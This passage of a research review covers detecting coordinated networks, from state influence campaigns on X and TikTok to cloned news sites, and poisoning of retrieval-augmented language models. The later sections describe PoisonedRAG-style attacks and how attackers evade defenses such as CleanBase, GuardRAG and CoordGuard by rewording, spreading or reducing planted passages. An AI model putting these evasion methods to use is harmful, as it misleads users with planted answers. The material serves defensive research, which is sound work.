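*I*(*S*) = Π(1 − *cP*)

where *P* is the probability that *S* and an earlier source are connected, and Π means multiplying the results for all the earlier sources. Suppose three sources agree, every pair has a 40% chance of being connected and *c* is 0.8. Their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14 instead of 3. This avoids a sharp cutoff, since weak evidence of copying reduces a vote slightly and strong evidence reduces it a lot.

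Deleting a source makes a stronger assumption. In the earlier calculation, it is equivalent to saying the source favors a claim by 1 to 1, which means that nothing it publishes is evidence for or against the claim. That may be fair for a network that prints whatever its sponsor wants, but not for aid agencies that jointly publish an evacuation notice. A coordination detector also can't catch a source that lies on its own.

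Counting a cluster as one source often achieves most of what deleting it would. If five connected sites support the claim in the earlier example and three independent sources contradict it with equal strength, counting every site separately gives the claim a probability of 20%. Counting the cluster once reduces this to about 5%, and deleting it reduces it to about 3%. Deletion therefore adds little here, and it risks losing a legitimate syndicated story.

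Metales and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated stream of news about true and false claims, where each false claim had one original report and ten copies. Showing a model one report from each detected group, instead of every report, cut the share of copied false claims it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

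A stricter rule used no model and accepted a claim only if two separate groups reported it. It rejected half of the true claims because they had only one origin, yet it accepted 57% of the copied false ones. The detector caught 92% of copies but had only a 43% chance of catching all ten, and any copy it missed counted as a second source.

Choosing which copy to keep creates another risk. Metales and colleagues kept the earliest report in each group. On the open web, an operator could copy a genuine article, change a few details and give it an earlier date. The filter would then keep the altered version. Dating each page by the crawler's first visit instead of its stated date would make this harder.

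Merging also depends on finding the cluster. The text detector that Metales and colleagues used linked none of the copies that language models had reworded. A second detector flagged reports that added few new names or figures. It caught 91% of the rewrites by Phi-4, but only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source with another article. Neither detector could link two sites that agreed on a lie and wrote their articles separately. Ownership records or repeated synchrony might connect such sites, since those signals don't depend on copied text.

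Even perfect merging of copies can't stop a false claim in a data void, where no other source contradicts it. The 14% in the earlier calculation assumes that a model keeps its initial low confidence in a claim, but some models don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims about invented people after a single report, so removing the copies could do little to prevent this.

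## Tests on known networks of accounts and websites

Researchers outside the platforms first used coordination networks mainly to study influence campaigns that a platform had already removed. In 2020, Vargas, Emami and Traynor wrote in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* that it was an open question whether the same tools could detect a campaign in the first place.

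Testing a detector requires ground truth, a reliable record of which accounts belonged to a campaign. Most of these records come from the platforms. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025) combines posts from 26 platform-verified campaigns with over 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time. A tester can hide the labels, run a detector on the combined data and count how many campaign accounts it finds.

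### Campaigns that Twitter had identified

In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) looked for small campaigns inside large public conversations. They chose four topics on which Twitter had reported Chinese, Iranian or Russian operations, and mixed the operations' tweets into a much larger pool of other users' tweets.

The detector combines two kinds of weak evidence. It looks for signs of a throwaway or automated account, such as an empty profile, very few past tweets, unusual posting software or more than 100 tweets a day. It also identifies 40 hashtags that attract an unusually high share of such accounts. A Bayesian model then sorts the accounts into one large group of ordinary users and a few small groups whose members combine these signs and hashtags in unusual ways.

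The model estimates the probability that each account belongs to the campaign, and the analyst has to choose a cutoff for flagging accounts. A strict cutoff causes few false alarms but misses much of the campaign. To measure performance across cutoffs, Smith and colleagues averaged precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign) over all levels of recall (the share of the campaign's accounts that are flagged). A perfect detector scores 1, and flagging accounts at random scores about the campaign's share of all accounts.

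| Topic and operator | Campaign accounts | Random flagging | Account signs only | Hashtags only | Both | Both, trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang (China) | About 1,300 among 450,000 | 0.003 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong (China) | About 2,100 among 970,000 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US presidential debates (Iran) | 59 among 110,000 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
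| Black Lives Matter (Russia) | 121 among 70,000 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Combining the two kinds of evidence helped on every topic, and on Xinjiang the combined score was more than twice that of the better kind alone. The 2025 journal version also reports that the detector did much better than two existing methods that also work without labels. Results varied widely between campaigns. On Black Lives Matter, the detector did 76 times better than chance, but averaged over all levels of recall, about seven in eight of the accounts it flagged were not on Twitter's list. The grouping also changed from run to run, so Smith and colleagues averaged the results of 20 runs for most topics and 40 for Black Lives Matter.

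The test may have been easier than a live search. The ordinary tweets about Black Lives Matter dated from June 2016 but were included only if they were still accessible in July 2023. The pool therefore lacked other spammers and impostors whom Twitter had removed in those seven years, the accounts a detector would most easily confuse with a campaign.

Results also depend on the time window. Panayiotou and colleagues tested this on 14 labelled campaigns by linking accounts that reposted the same post within a given window. In the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria campaigns, more than 80% of very short windows contained a community made up mostly of campaign accounts, with few ordinary users mixed in. In the Armenian campaign and one of two Venezuelan campaigns, short windows almost never did. Longer windows revealed more of the slower campaigns but generally drew in more ordinary users, so an analyst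 who doesn't know a campaign's pace in advance can't know which window suits it.

These precision figures cover only the windows in which campaign accounts formed the majority of at least one community. An analyst without labels couldn't tell which windows those were, and would also have far more communities to check. For one Chinese campaign, the average number of communities rose from about three with ten-second windows to 576 with one-day windows. Picking the communities whose members most often repost the same things wouldn't solve this, because Panayiotou and colleagues found little connection between how often members did so and the share of campaign accounts. Overlapping the windows also made little difference, perhaps because their method already got the same benefit from merging neighboring windows.

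*Unmasking the web of deceit*, which used 49 million tweets from six countries, found that the usual ways of filtering a similarity network, the final step in detection, did not consistently identify the accounts driving a campaign. An alternative is to keep the accounts with the highest centrality, meaning those that resemble many accounts that also resemble many others. Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, report that this method had a precision above 99% on several verified operations when the cutoff was strict. A strict cutoff suits a filter that removes sources, but it can leave much of a network in place.

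### Searching for new networks during the 2024 US election

Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, used similar methods to look for networks not yet identified during the 2024 US election. They collected 6.0 million posts from X, 4.3 million from Telegram and 46,310 from Facebook, all from May and June. They compared accounts by the links they shared, within and across platforms, and separately compared the text of posts within each platform.

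The link comparison identified 33 Telegram channels and 19 X accounts. The Telegram channels most often shared links to RT, a Russian state outlet, and its video service Ruptly, which together received about 4,000 shares. The X accounts shared links to Fox News, one of the largest American news organizations, 880 times, and to no other site more than 13 times.

The text comparison identified 57 channels on Telegram, 221 accounts on X and 16 on Facebook. The researchers inspected the Facebook accounts and found that all 16 were associated with The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. They found nothing misleading or inflammatory in the accounts' posts, apart from one news item quoting a politician's accusation about Joe Biden. The detector had probably found a publisher promoting its own programs on its own pages. This is coordination, but it would be a mistake to filter it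 out as deceptive.

The two methods flagged almost entirely different accounts as coordinated. Their lists overlapped by 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and zero on Facebook. Cinus and colleagues took this to mean that different networks use different tactics. It could also mean that one method was mostly finding something other than deceptive networks. Without labels, there is no way to calculate how often either method was right.

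In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to about 793,000 election videos that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024. To detect synchronous posting, they linked users who repeatedly posted in the same short intervals, such as five minutes, and then kept only the strongest links and the most central accounts.

Four clusters remained for August. One promoted a film about a candidate, and another was made up of accounts with "news" in their names that TikTok later suspended. A third sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and the fourth posted identical videos about the stock market. In September the method found accounts soliciting donations for families in Gaza, some of which used the same PayPal links, and a group promoting a presidential candidate. The researchers had also identified about 38% of that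 group by their identical hashtag sequences.

The hashtag evidence was especially strong. In August, 68 accounts used exactly the same sequences of hashtags, had usernames beginning with the same candidate's name and put the same watermark on their videos. More than a third of the videos had computer-generated voices. The accounts were open about whom they supported, so the deception was probably in making a centrally run operation look like 68 separate fans.

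Other signals failed. Comparing video transcripts connected so many users that no useful clusters emerged, because people constantly reuse clips of speeches and news broadcasts. Users who replied to similar people were mostly sincere partisans, and those who posted similar comments had often just watched the same news videos. A web filter would have the same problem with quotations, since many unconnected sites quote the same speech.

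Luceri and colleagues checked the clusters by hand, looking for further evidence such as shared profile pictures and swapped usernames. They also tried different filtering settings and reported the clearest patterns. These methods are reasonable for discovering networks, but they don't give an error rate for a detector that runs automatically with fixed settings. The X, Telegram and TikTok studies also share several authors and much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three unrelated teams had agreed.

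### From accounts to the sources they share

A coordinated network on social media can lead investigators to the websites it promotes. Minici and colleagues compared the links that X users shared in May 2024 and found 34 accounts whose links closely matched. Fifteen used the same line in their profiles to ask whether readers were tired of fake news and invite them to click a link. The accounts promoted six mock news outlets, four of which were identical copies under different names. The detector had not used any information about the sites' quality, so the cloned sites were independent evidence that the network was deceptive.

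One of the six sites had received more than 9,000 shares from these accounts. All six had gone offline by the time the study appeared, so a source filter would have had only a few months to catch them, although any copies already in a training crawl would remain there.

In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino and his colleagues studied political news stories from the six months before Italy's 2018 general election and the 2019 European election. They searched for Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles that repeatedly shared the same stories within a very short time. Some of the networks they found were openly political, while others included pages that posed as entertainment. They concluded that such coordination was strongly associated with the spread of "problematic information", which includes propaganda and satire as well as false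 news.

Giglietto, Righetti and Marino (2020), in *Coordinated Link Sharing Behavior as a Signal*, proposed using networks of accounts that share links in coordination to keep lists of suspect news sources up to date. Fact-checkers' lists quickly become obsolete because a banned site can return under a new name, but the accounts that promote it may lead investigators to the new site. In three datasets, coordinated sharing was consistently associated with a higher risk of encountering problematic sources. The lists of accounts also need regular updating, and Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2023) designed a procedure for this during the 2022 Italian election, described in *A Workflow to Detect, Monitor, and Update Lists*.

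An association like this is a good reason for a person to examine a source, but a poor reason to remove it automatically. A deceptive network can share honest sources, as the one targeting Armenia's elections did. In *Adapting to Mitigation Efforts*, Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues (2020) followed a coordinated Facebook network that began posting links to La Repubblica and La Stampa, two respected Italian newspapers. If a filter penalized every site such a network promoted, anyone with enough fake accounts could get a newspaper penalized by posting links to it.

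Coordinated sharing can also serve public health. *The spread of pro- and anti-vaccine views by coordinated communities on facebook* examined 3.47 million public posts from Britain and the United States between January 2020 and October 2022. Anti-vaccine groups that coordinated their link sharing spread a disproportionate amount of problematic or unverifiable material, while coordinated pro-vaccine groups promoted institutional sources.

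### Clusters of news websites

The test closest to what a source filter would do covers only websites. In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) crawled 4,076 English-language news sites daily from January 2022 to July 2023 and collected 29 million articles. They drew the sites mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings organization, and used its ratings to classify 2,061 as reliable, 1,012 as mixed and 1,003 as unreliable.

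Hanley and colleagues divided the articles into passages of up to 100 words and used a language model to group passages about the same event or issue, which gave about 146,000 stories. For each story, they listed the sites in order of publication. An algorithm called NETINF then used these lists to infer which sites had most plausibly picked up stories from which others. NETINF was likely to link two sites if one published soon after the other across many stories.

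This avoids the need for exact posting times, which a web crawler rarely has. But NETINF assumes that each site got a story from exactly one other site in the collection. If two newspapers independently print the same agency report, NETINF may infer that one influenced the other. The links it infers are therefore evidence of a regular pattern but don't prove that one site copied another.

To look for coordination, Hanley and colleagues took about 40,000 stories that came mostly from unreliable and mixed sites and divided the resulting network into clusters. They described four large ones:

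| Sites in the cluster | What they were |
|---|---|
| 885 | Mostly mainstream and tabloid sites, including local television stations |
| 492 | Local news sites |
| 338 | Supposedly local news sites run by one company, Metric Media |
| 334 | International sites, including Russia's Sputnik and the Saudi-owned Al Arabiya |

The 338 sites had innocuous names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. Hanley and colleagues looked up their registrations and found that all used the same registrar, Epik. They traced the sites to Metric Media, which uses algorithms to produce articles and promotes right-wing views. The sites largely repeated the same text.

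The method picked out hundreds of sites with one owner from a collection of thousands, which is impressive, but clustering alone would not have identified them as suspicious. If a filter had flagged all four clusters, only about one in six of the flagged sites would have belonged to Metric Media. The names, registrations and repeated text distinguished the Metric Media sites from the 492 local sites in a neighboring cluster. Whether they fit the definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior depends on how clearly Metric Media disclosed its ownership to readers, which the publication pattern can't show.

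Centrality worked well for accounts on X but would be a dangerous signal for websites. Across all the stories, the most influential sites by this measure included Yahoo, the Associated Press and the Daily Mail. The X network records similar behavior, while the website network records the apparent flow of stories, so the two are not directly comparable. But news agencies are central because many outlets rely on them, so a filter that treated centrality as evidence of manipulation would remove agencies such as the Associated Press first.

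Hanley and colleagues also tried to identify unreliable sites by their opinions. A classifier given only the people, organizations and subjects each site favored or opposed separated unreliable sites from the rest with 85.9% accuracy, but labeling every site reliable or mixed would have been right about 75% of the time. The unreliable sites' most distinctive opinions included opposition to vaccines and to Pfizer. Using such a classifier as a filter would mean judging sites partly by their views, which platforms had tried to avoid by focusing on behavior.

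### A system in use at a video platform

In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Google engineers Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system that removes groups of channels that mass-produce AI-generated spam videos. They report that a major online video platform used it to remove 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels in six months.

Mathur, Liu and colleagues explain in a fuller account that the system uses two separate tests. One uses private data, such as when accounts act and how they use Google's software interfaces, to find accounts that the same person or program probably controls. The other checks the videos, their descriptions and the pace of uploads for signs of mass-produced AI content. The system targets clusters of accounts that both tests flag. It acts automatically when a language model's confidence is very high and sends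 unclear cases to human reviewers.

The content test was correct for 95% of the channels it marked for automatic removal in two categories, computer-generated narration and sexual material. It caught 83% of the offending channels that used computer-generated narration and 68% of those with sexual material. In a category covering shocking and gory videos, only 72% of its automatic approvals were correct. The engineers also report that fewer than 1% of the system's decisions were overturned. This is encouraging, but if the figure counts successful appeals, it would miss people who were wrongly removed and never appealed.

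Neither version of the paper reports how accurate the coordination test is on its own. The average cluster had only 2.6 channels, far below SynchroTrap's minimum of about 200 accounts. Two or three channels provide little behavior to compare, so detection probably depended heavily on the private data and the content test. An AI company could also require both coordination and a separate sign of abuse, but it would have to rely on public data.

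### What the labels leave out

Using platform takedowns as ground truth can make a detector look less precise than it is. By October 25, 2024, X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts that Minici and colleagues found and restricted two. If a tester counted only the suspended accounts as genuine members of a network, the detector's precision would be 8 out of 34, or about 24%. But the cloned websites and matching profiles suggest that the true figure was much higher. TikTok had likewise removed only a small fraction of the accounts that Luceri and colleagues identified.

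Missing labels make a detector's precision look worse than it is, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, but they can also make its recall look better. A test can count only the campaigns that a platform found, which are probably easier to detect than those it missed. If the platform found them through synchronized posting, a detector that looks for synchronized posting has an advantage in the test. It could score well and still miss all campaigns coordinated in other ways.

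Tests also need a realistic sample of ordinary users. Earlier research suggested that different governments were coordinating their influence campaigns on Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) reexamined this claim using several kinds of behavior and a control group of ordinary accounts. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said that "no country or state is coordinating with other states" (Lee, *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations*, 2025). Two governments' accounts may share hashtags and links because they are discussing the same events, and a control group shows how much of this overlap is normal.

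Even with good labels and controls, test results apply only to the collection they came from. Smith and colleagues chose topics and dates on which they knew an operation had been active. Hanley and colleagues started from lists of rated news sites, which would miss short-lived sites like those in the X network. The open web also contains shops, manuals, forums and personal pages, many of which share templates or product descriptions for ordinary reasons. None of these studies measured how often a detector would wrongly flag such pages.

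An AI company could measure its filter's precision on the sources it actually handles. Investigators would work out who ran a random sample of the flagged sources, as Facebook did with the accounts that SynchroTrap caught. Estimating what the filter missed would be much harder. If one in every 1,000 unflagged sites belonged to a deceptive network, investigators would have to examine about 1,000 sites to find one, and they might not recognize it.

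## Experiments with poisoned document collections

Researchers who study attacks on retrieval plant the poisoned documents themselves. They take a public collection such as Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, choose some questions, invent a wrong answer to each and add passages that support it. Because they know exactly which documents are poisoned, they can measure both what a filter misses and what it wrongly removes. A tester who relies on a platform's takedown list can't be sure which accounts really belonged to a network.

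Many of these experiments use or adapt an attack called PoisonedRAG, which usually plants five passages per question. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that five passages are enough to make the model give the planted answer more than 90% of the time. The passages have one author and support one answer, so they form a small coordinated network of documents rather than accounts.

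### How a few passages become the majority

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu), a paper for The Web Conference 2027, reports how often planted passages reach the model. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a language model generated a wrong answer and three encyclopedia-style passages supporting it. The researchers added these to 50 passages found by keyword search, and a retriever picked the best five. At least one planted passage was among the five in 94.1% of cases. All three were in 52.9%, which made them a majority of the passages the model received, although three passages are a negligible share of a large collection.

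This test made the attack easier because the planted passages skipped the keyword search. When Li and colleagues put them in the searchable collection, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases, and a majority did in only 19.9%. But when any planted passage reached the top five, the model gave the planted answer 51.3% of the time, almost as often as before (57.6%).

An attacker doesn't need a majority of the passages to fool an undefended model. In another test, Li and colleagues kept the question and the genuine passages the same and changed only the number of planted ones. The model gave the planted answer 6.4% of the time with no planted passages, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three, so the first accounted for most of the increase. The number of planted passages matters much more to defenses that treat agreement as a sign of reliability.

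### Defenses that rely on agreement

RobustRAG has the model answer the question from separate passages, or small groups of them, and then takes a vote. ReliabilityRAG also gets an answer from each document, then keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other. Both methods have mathematical guarantees that hold only if the attacker controls a limited part of the retrieved evidence. With short answers, the largest set without contradictions consists of the documents that give the most common answer, so the two methods gave identical results in the tests by Li and colleagues.

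Those results depended heavily on how many planted passages the retriever returned. The planted answer won 22.8% of the time with one, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Two passages out of five can win a vote if the other three don't agree. For example, if two planted passages give the answer Lyon and the genuine ones give Paris, Marseille and no answer, Lyon wins. Voting treats each passage as independent evidence, the same mistake that made five copied reports look convincing in the earlier calculation.

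Overall, the two defenses lowered attack success only from 57.6% to 51.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 32.8% to 21.6%. Li and colleagues calculate attack success only over questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted passage. Retrieving more documents helps if the attacker doesn't respond by planting more passages. With 20 documents and three planted passages, RobustRAG cut attack success from 51.7% to 20.5%.

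Other researchers found the same pattern. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o ten candidate documents for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, another Wikipedia collection. ReliabilityRAG cut the attack success rate from 32% to 16% when there were three planted passages, but raised it from 30% to 46% when there were five. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph and tested it on Natural Questions with five planted passages per question. It missed 93.5% of the planted passages and removed 45.8% of the genuine ones. The planted passages agree with each other, so they form the largest consistent group, and the filter discards the passages that contradict them.

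### CleanBase: scanning the whole collection

Cluster-based filters take the opposite approach and treat close agreement as a reason for suspicion. CleanBase, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CleanBase*, scans a whole collection before anyone asks a question. Its steps closely resemble those of an account detector:

1. CleanBase connects each document to the ten whose vectors are most similar to its own.
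2. CleanBase samples half of these edges and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarity scores. It then drops every edge that does not exceed the threshold τ = μ + *z*σ, where *z* is normally 2.5.
3. It searches for cliques, groups of at least three documents in which every document has an edge to every other, and removes all the documents in them.

Suppose the mean similarity is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The threshold is then 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.90. Five planted passages with pairwise similarities of 0.93 keep their ten edges and form a clique. Two genuine articles about the same event with a similarity of 0.85 lose their edge. A clique is a stricter requirement than the connected components SynchroTrap uses.

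Without the threshold in the second step, CleanBase wrongly flagged more than 99% of genuine documents, because almost every document belongs to some group of near neighbors.

On HotpotQA, CleanBase cut PoisonedRAG's attack success from 97% to 6%. Across six collections and nine attacks, it cut average attack success from about 70% to 9%. It did much worse against a version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker has access to the retriever and tunes each passage separately to match the question, which makes the passages less similar to each other. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 72.6% of these passages, and attack success fell only from 91% to 73%.

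The choice of encoder matters just as much. CleanBase missed 9.6% of the ordinary PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions with its usual encoder and 92.6% with ANCE, another widely used encoder.

CleanBase's false-positive rate was 1.8% on Natural Questions and 4.0% on HotpotQA. These rates are low, but the collections are so large that CleanBase removed about 48,000 genuine passages from Natural Questions and more than 200,000 from HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, it also removed about 450 of the 500 planted passages, so its precision there was around 1%.

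Jin and colleagues found that this barely affected ordinary questions, which they attribute to overlap among the genuine documents. They also wrote questions about documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. On these questions, the retriever found 85.0% of the right documents, down from 93.8%. This drop probably understates the harm for questions about documents that CleanBase removed. In the three largest collections, PromptGuard, one of the other detectors, had far more false positives than CleanBase, so most of the questions were probably about documents that CleanBase had kept.

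CleanBase could delete many more legitimate documents from a news collection. Three of the six collections came from Wikipedia, which seldom publishes the same article several times, but Metales and colleagues found that near-copies are common in news. If three newspapers print the same agency report, their versions will probably form a clique, and CleanBase would delete all three instead of merging them.

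### GuardRAG: pruning the retrieved documents

GuardRAG runs only after someone asks a question. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five, then looks for near-copies, meaning pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. It keeps only the higher-ranked document from each pair, so one copy remains after this stage.

Next, GuardRAG sets a distance threshold for grouping documents. It finds each document's distance to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances and looks for the biggest jump. If the jump is from *a* to *b*, the threshold is (*a* + *b*)/2. If this value exceeds 0.702, GuardRAG sets the threshold to zero instead, so that loosely related documents don't end up in one group. A clustering algorithm then starts with each document on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups until the remaining groups are further apart than the threshold.

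Finally, GuardRAG gives each cluster of three or more documents a suspicion score:

*S* = *r* × log(*n* + 1) × 1/(*d* + ε)

Here *r* is the cosine similarity between the question and the center of the cluster, *n* is the number of documents in the cluster and *d* is their average distance from the center. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A cluster scores highly if it is relevant, large and tight. GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score and gives the model the remaining documents.

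Jiao and colleagues show how this works with a question about Peter Schmeichel, whom a football statistics body voted the world's best goalkeeper in 1992. Five planted passages called him the world's best defender. Their nearest-neighbor distances ran from 0.319 to 0.362, and the next document's distance was 0.611. The threshold was therefore the midpoint between 0.362 and 0.611, or about 0.486. The five passages formed a cluster, GuardRAG removed it, and the model gave the right answer.

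With five planted passages per question, GuardRAG reduced attack success on HotpotQA from 77% to 6% for Llama-2-13B and from 30% to 8% for GPT-4o. Retrieving extra documents helps make up for evidence that the filter removes. In a test with three planted passages, pruning a set of five documents cut attack success from 76% to 8%, but the model answered only 60% of questions correctly. Pruning a set of ten raised accuracy to 86%, while retrieving ten documents without pruning hardly helped.

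The method fails when the genuine documents are as alike as the planted ones. One question asked which county contains Macungie, a town in Pennsylvania. Five planted passages named Montgomery County and four genuine ones named Lehigh County. Since all nine were about the same town, GuardRAG put them in one cluster and removed them, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered Lehigh County, presumably because it had learned this in training, but it no longer had a source to cite.

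Jiao and colleagues also tested collections with no planted passages. Adding exact or near-exact copies of correct passages left accuracy at 90%, because GuardRAG merged the copies. Adding paraphrases instead lowered accuracy to 72%, and the filter removed over a third of the genuine documents. News organizations' own reports of the same event form a collection similar to the one with paraphrases.

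### CoordGuard: scoring groups by relevance

CoordGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, also examines only the retrieved documents. It gives each pair of passages a weight:

*W*ᵢⱼ = *S*ᵢⱼ × min(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

*S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two passages, and *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are their relevance scores, measured as similarity to the question. If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 and both have a relevance of 0.8, the weight is 0.72. If one has a relevance of only 0.4, the weight falls to 0.36. Taking the minimum of the two relevance scores prevents a highly relevant passage from making up for an irrelevant one.

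CoordGuard then compares each weight with the others for the same question. It subtracts their median, divides by their typical distance from the median, and keeps the edge if the result is above 1. The connected components with at least two passages are the candidate groups. Each gets a score Φ:

Φ = *D* × *R* × log(1 + *n*)

*D* is the average similarity within the group, *R* is its average relevance to the question and *n* is its size. The formula is nearly the same as GuardRAG's, although the two filters form their groups differently.

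In its strict mode, CoordGuard removes the highest-scoring group whenever there is one. Its calibrated gate removes the group only if its score is unusually high compared with scores from clean questions, for example above 80% of them. On Natural Questions, Li and colleagues compared both modes with other defenses, including TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved passages to remove suspicious groups and can then check what remains against the model's own knowledge.

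| Defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, with the knowledge check | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| CoordGuard, calibrated gate | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| CoordGuard, strict mode | 16.7% | 19.2% |

The strict mode stopped the most attacks but lost more than two-fifths of the correct answers on clean questions. It removed passages from 90% of clean questions, usually about half of the five. The gate lost few correct answers but let through about twice as many attacks. It performed similarly to TrustRAG's simpler clustering in this test, though a slightly more aggressive gate did better than TrustRAG on both measures, with 26.7% attack success and 30.2% clean accuracy.

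The trade-off is this severe because the score separates attacked questions from clean ones poorly. When one attacked question was compared with one clean question, the attacked one scored higher only 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the encoder. Genuine passages about the same fact are also relevant to the question and similar to each other.

Of the clean questions on which the strict mode lowered accuracy, 80% depended on a single source, whose passages CoordGuard had removed as a group. Near-copies explained only 1%, so removing duplicates first would not have helped much. On HotpotQA, the strict mode lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but attacks still succeeded 30.9% of the time, down from 73.5%.

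Blocking a planted answer also doesn't guarantee a correct one. Li and colleagues looked at the questions on which the undefended model had given the planted answer. With the strict filter, the model answered 21.0% of them correctly, gave the planted answer to 12.2%, gave another wrong answer to 60.8% and declined to answer the rest. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%, but the lower ranks in that test contained no planted passages. When Li and colleagues forced planted passages into the replacements, the model gave the planted answer 75.9% of the time.

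They also tried a form of merging that kept one representative passage from each suspicious group. Clean accuracy rose to 27.7%, but attack success rose to 48.8%, about the same as with a single planted passage and no filter. Merging does little to stop an attack when one planted passage is so often enough to mislead the model.

### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows that a filter looks for similar passages can plant fewer passages or make them less alike. The three teams tested this with different questions, models and definitions of success, so their figures are not directly comparable.

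| Filter | Attack | Success without the filter | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | Ordinary PoisonedRAG | 53% | 8% |
| CleanBase | Reworded passages | 47% | 20% |
| CleanBase | Passages tuned to differ, using the filter's own encoder | 39% | 37% |
| GuardRAG | Ordinary PoisonedRAG | 77% | 6% |
| GuardRAG | Passages split into two groups with different content | 76% | 6% |
| GuardRAG | Passages selected with feedback from the filter | 77% | 23% |
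| CoordGuard, strict mode | Ordinary planted passages | 58% | 17% |
| CoordGuard, strict mode | Passages selected to lower the score | 59% | 22% |
| CoordGuard, strict mode | Passages selected to lower the score and still fool the model | 74% | 23% |
| CoordGuard, strict mode | Different invented evidence for the same answer | 68% | 14% |

CleanBase was the easiest to defeat. When attackers knew its encoder, it missed 96% of their passages. Jin and colleagues point out that such attacks lose some effectiveness, since passages that differ more are less effective, but the loss was modest. The ordinary version of the attack succeeded 49% of the time without any filter, and the adapted version succeeded about three-quarters as often.

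Splitting the planted passages into two groups failed against GuardRAG. GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, yet it removed 99% of the planted passages, so both groups must usually have ended up in the same cluster. Li and colleagues found that planted passages giving different evidence for the same answer also clustered together, because they all concerned the same question. Varied wording can defeat a filter for near-copies, as earlier work on "polymorphic sybil" attacks showed, but it doesn't always hide passages from filters that compare meaning.

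CoordGuard performed best in these tests, but Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes passages directly against the entire system. A less coordinated set of passages raised attack success under the filter to 29%. The calibrated gate, which an operator would be more likely to use, was more vulnerable. When it acted only on scores higher than 95% of those for clean questions, the attack designed to lower the score succeeded 50.5% of the time.

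An even simpler way to evade detection is to plant fewer passages. CleanBase can't detect two passages for one question, because a clique needs three. On a collection of financial questions, cutting the number from five to two lowered PoisonedRAG's success from 42% to 29%, and CleanBase then made no difference. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one passage, which leaves no coordination to find. Voting is strongest against a single passage, so an operator might combine it with a cluster-based filter.

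### Shortcuts in the tests

The planted passages in a test may be easier to recognize than those of a real attacker. Kumar and Sahaym found that PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every passage, so a filter could score well just by looking for the question. Of 21 published evaluations of defenses, at least eight used passages that contained the target question, and five others used passages that stood out by their length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 didn't report a false-positive rate at the setting the defense would use in practice.

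Attackers don't need to repeat the question in their passages. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the repeated question, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages. But RAGuard, a filter that scores each passage separately, missed 76.3% of them, up from 19.1%.

A shared opening sentence also makes passages more similar to each other, which could make a cluster-based filter look more effective than it is. This may have affected CleanBase, whose tests used PoisonedRAG's default settings. Jiao and colleagues' example passages for GuardRAG do not repeat the question. TrustRAG's clustering still worked fairly well without the shared sentence. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the published code on sets of five retrieved passages, omitting the sentence reduced the share of planted passages removed from 99.0% to 85.0%. With ten passages, the share fell only from 99.6% to 98.0%.

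Passage length was a more serious problem. In a medical collection, the planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, and TrustRAG's clustering caught all of them. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted passages to a normal length with shuffled words, the clustering missed 82.7% of them.

With the same fixed settings, it wrongly removed 1.4% of genuine medical documents but 66.5% of genuine financial ones. An operator therefore has to check the threshold on its own collection, and again whenever the encoder or the type of document changes.

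### Adding time, demand and source

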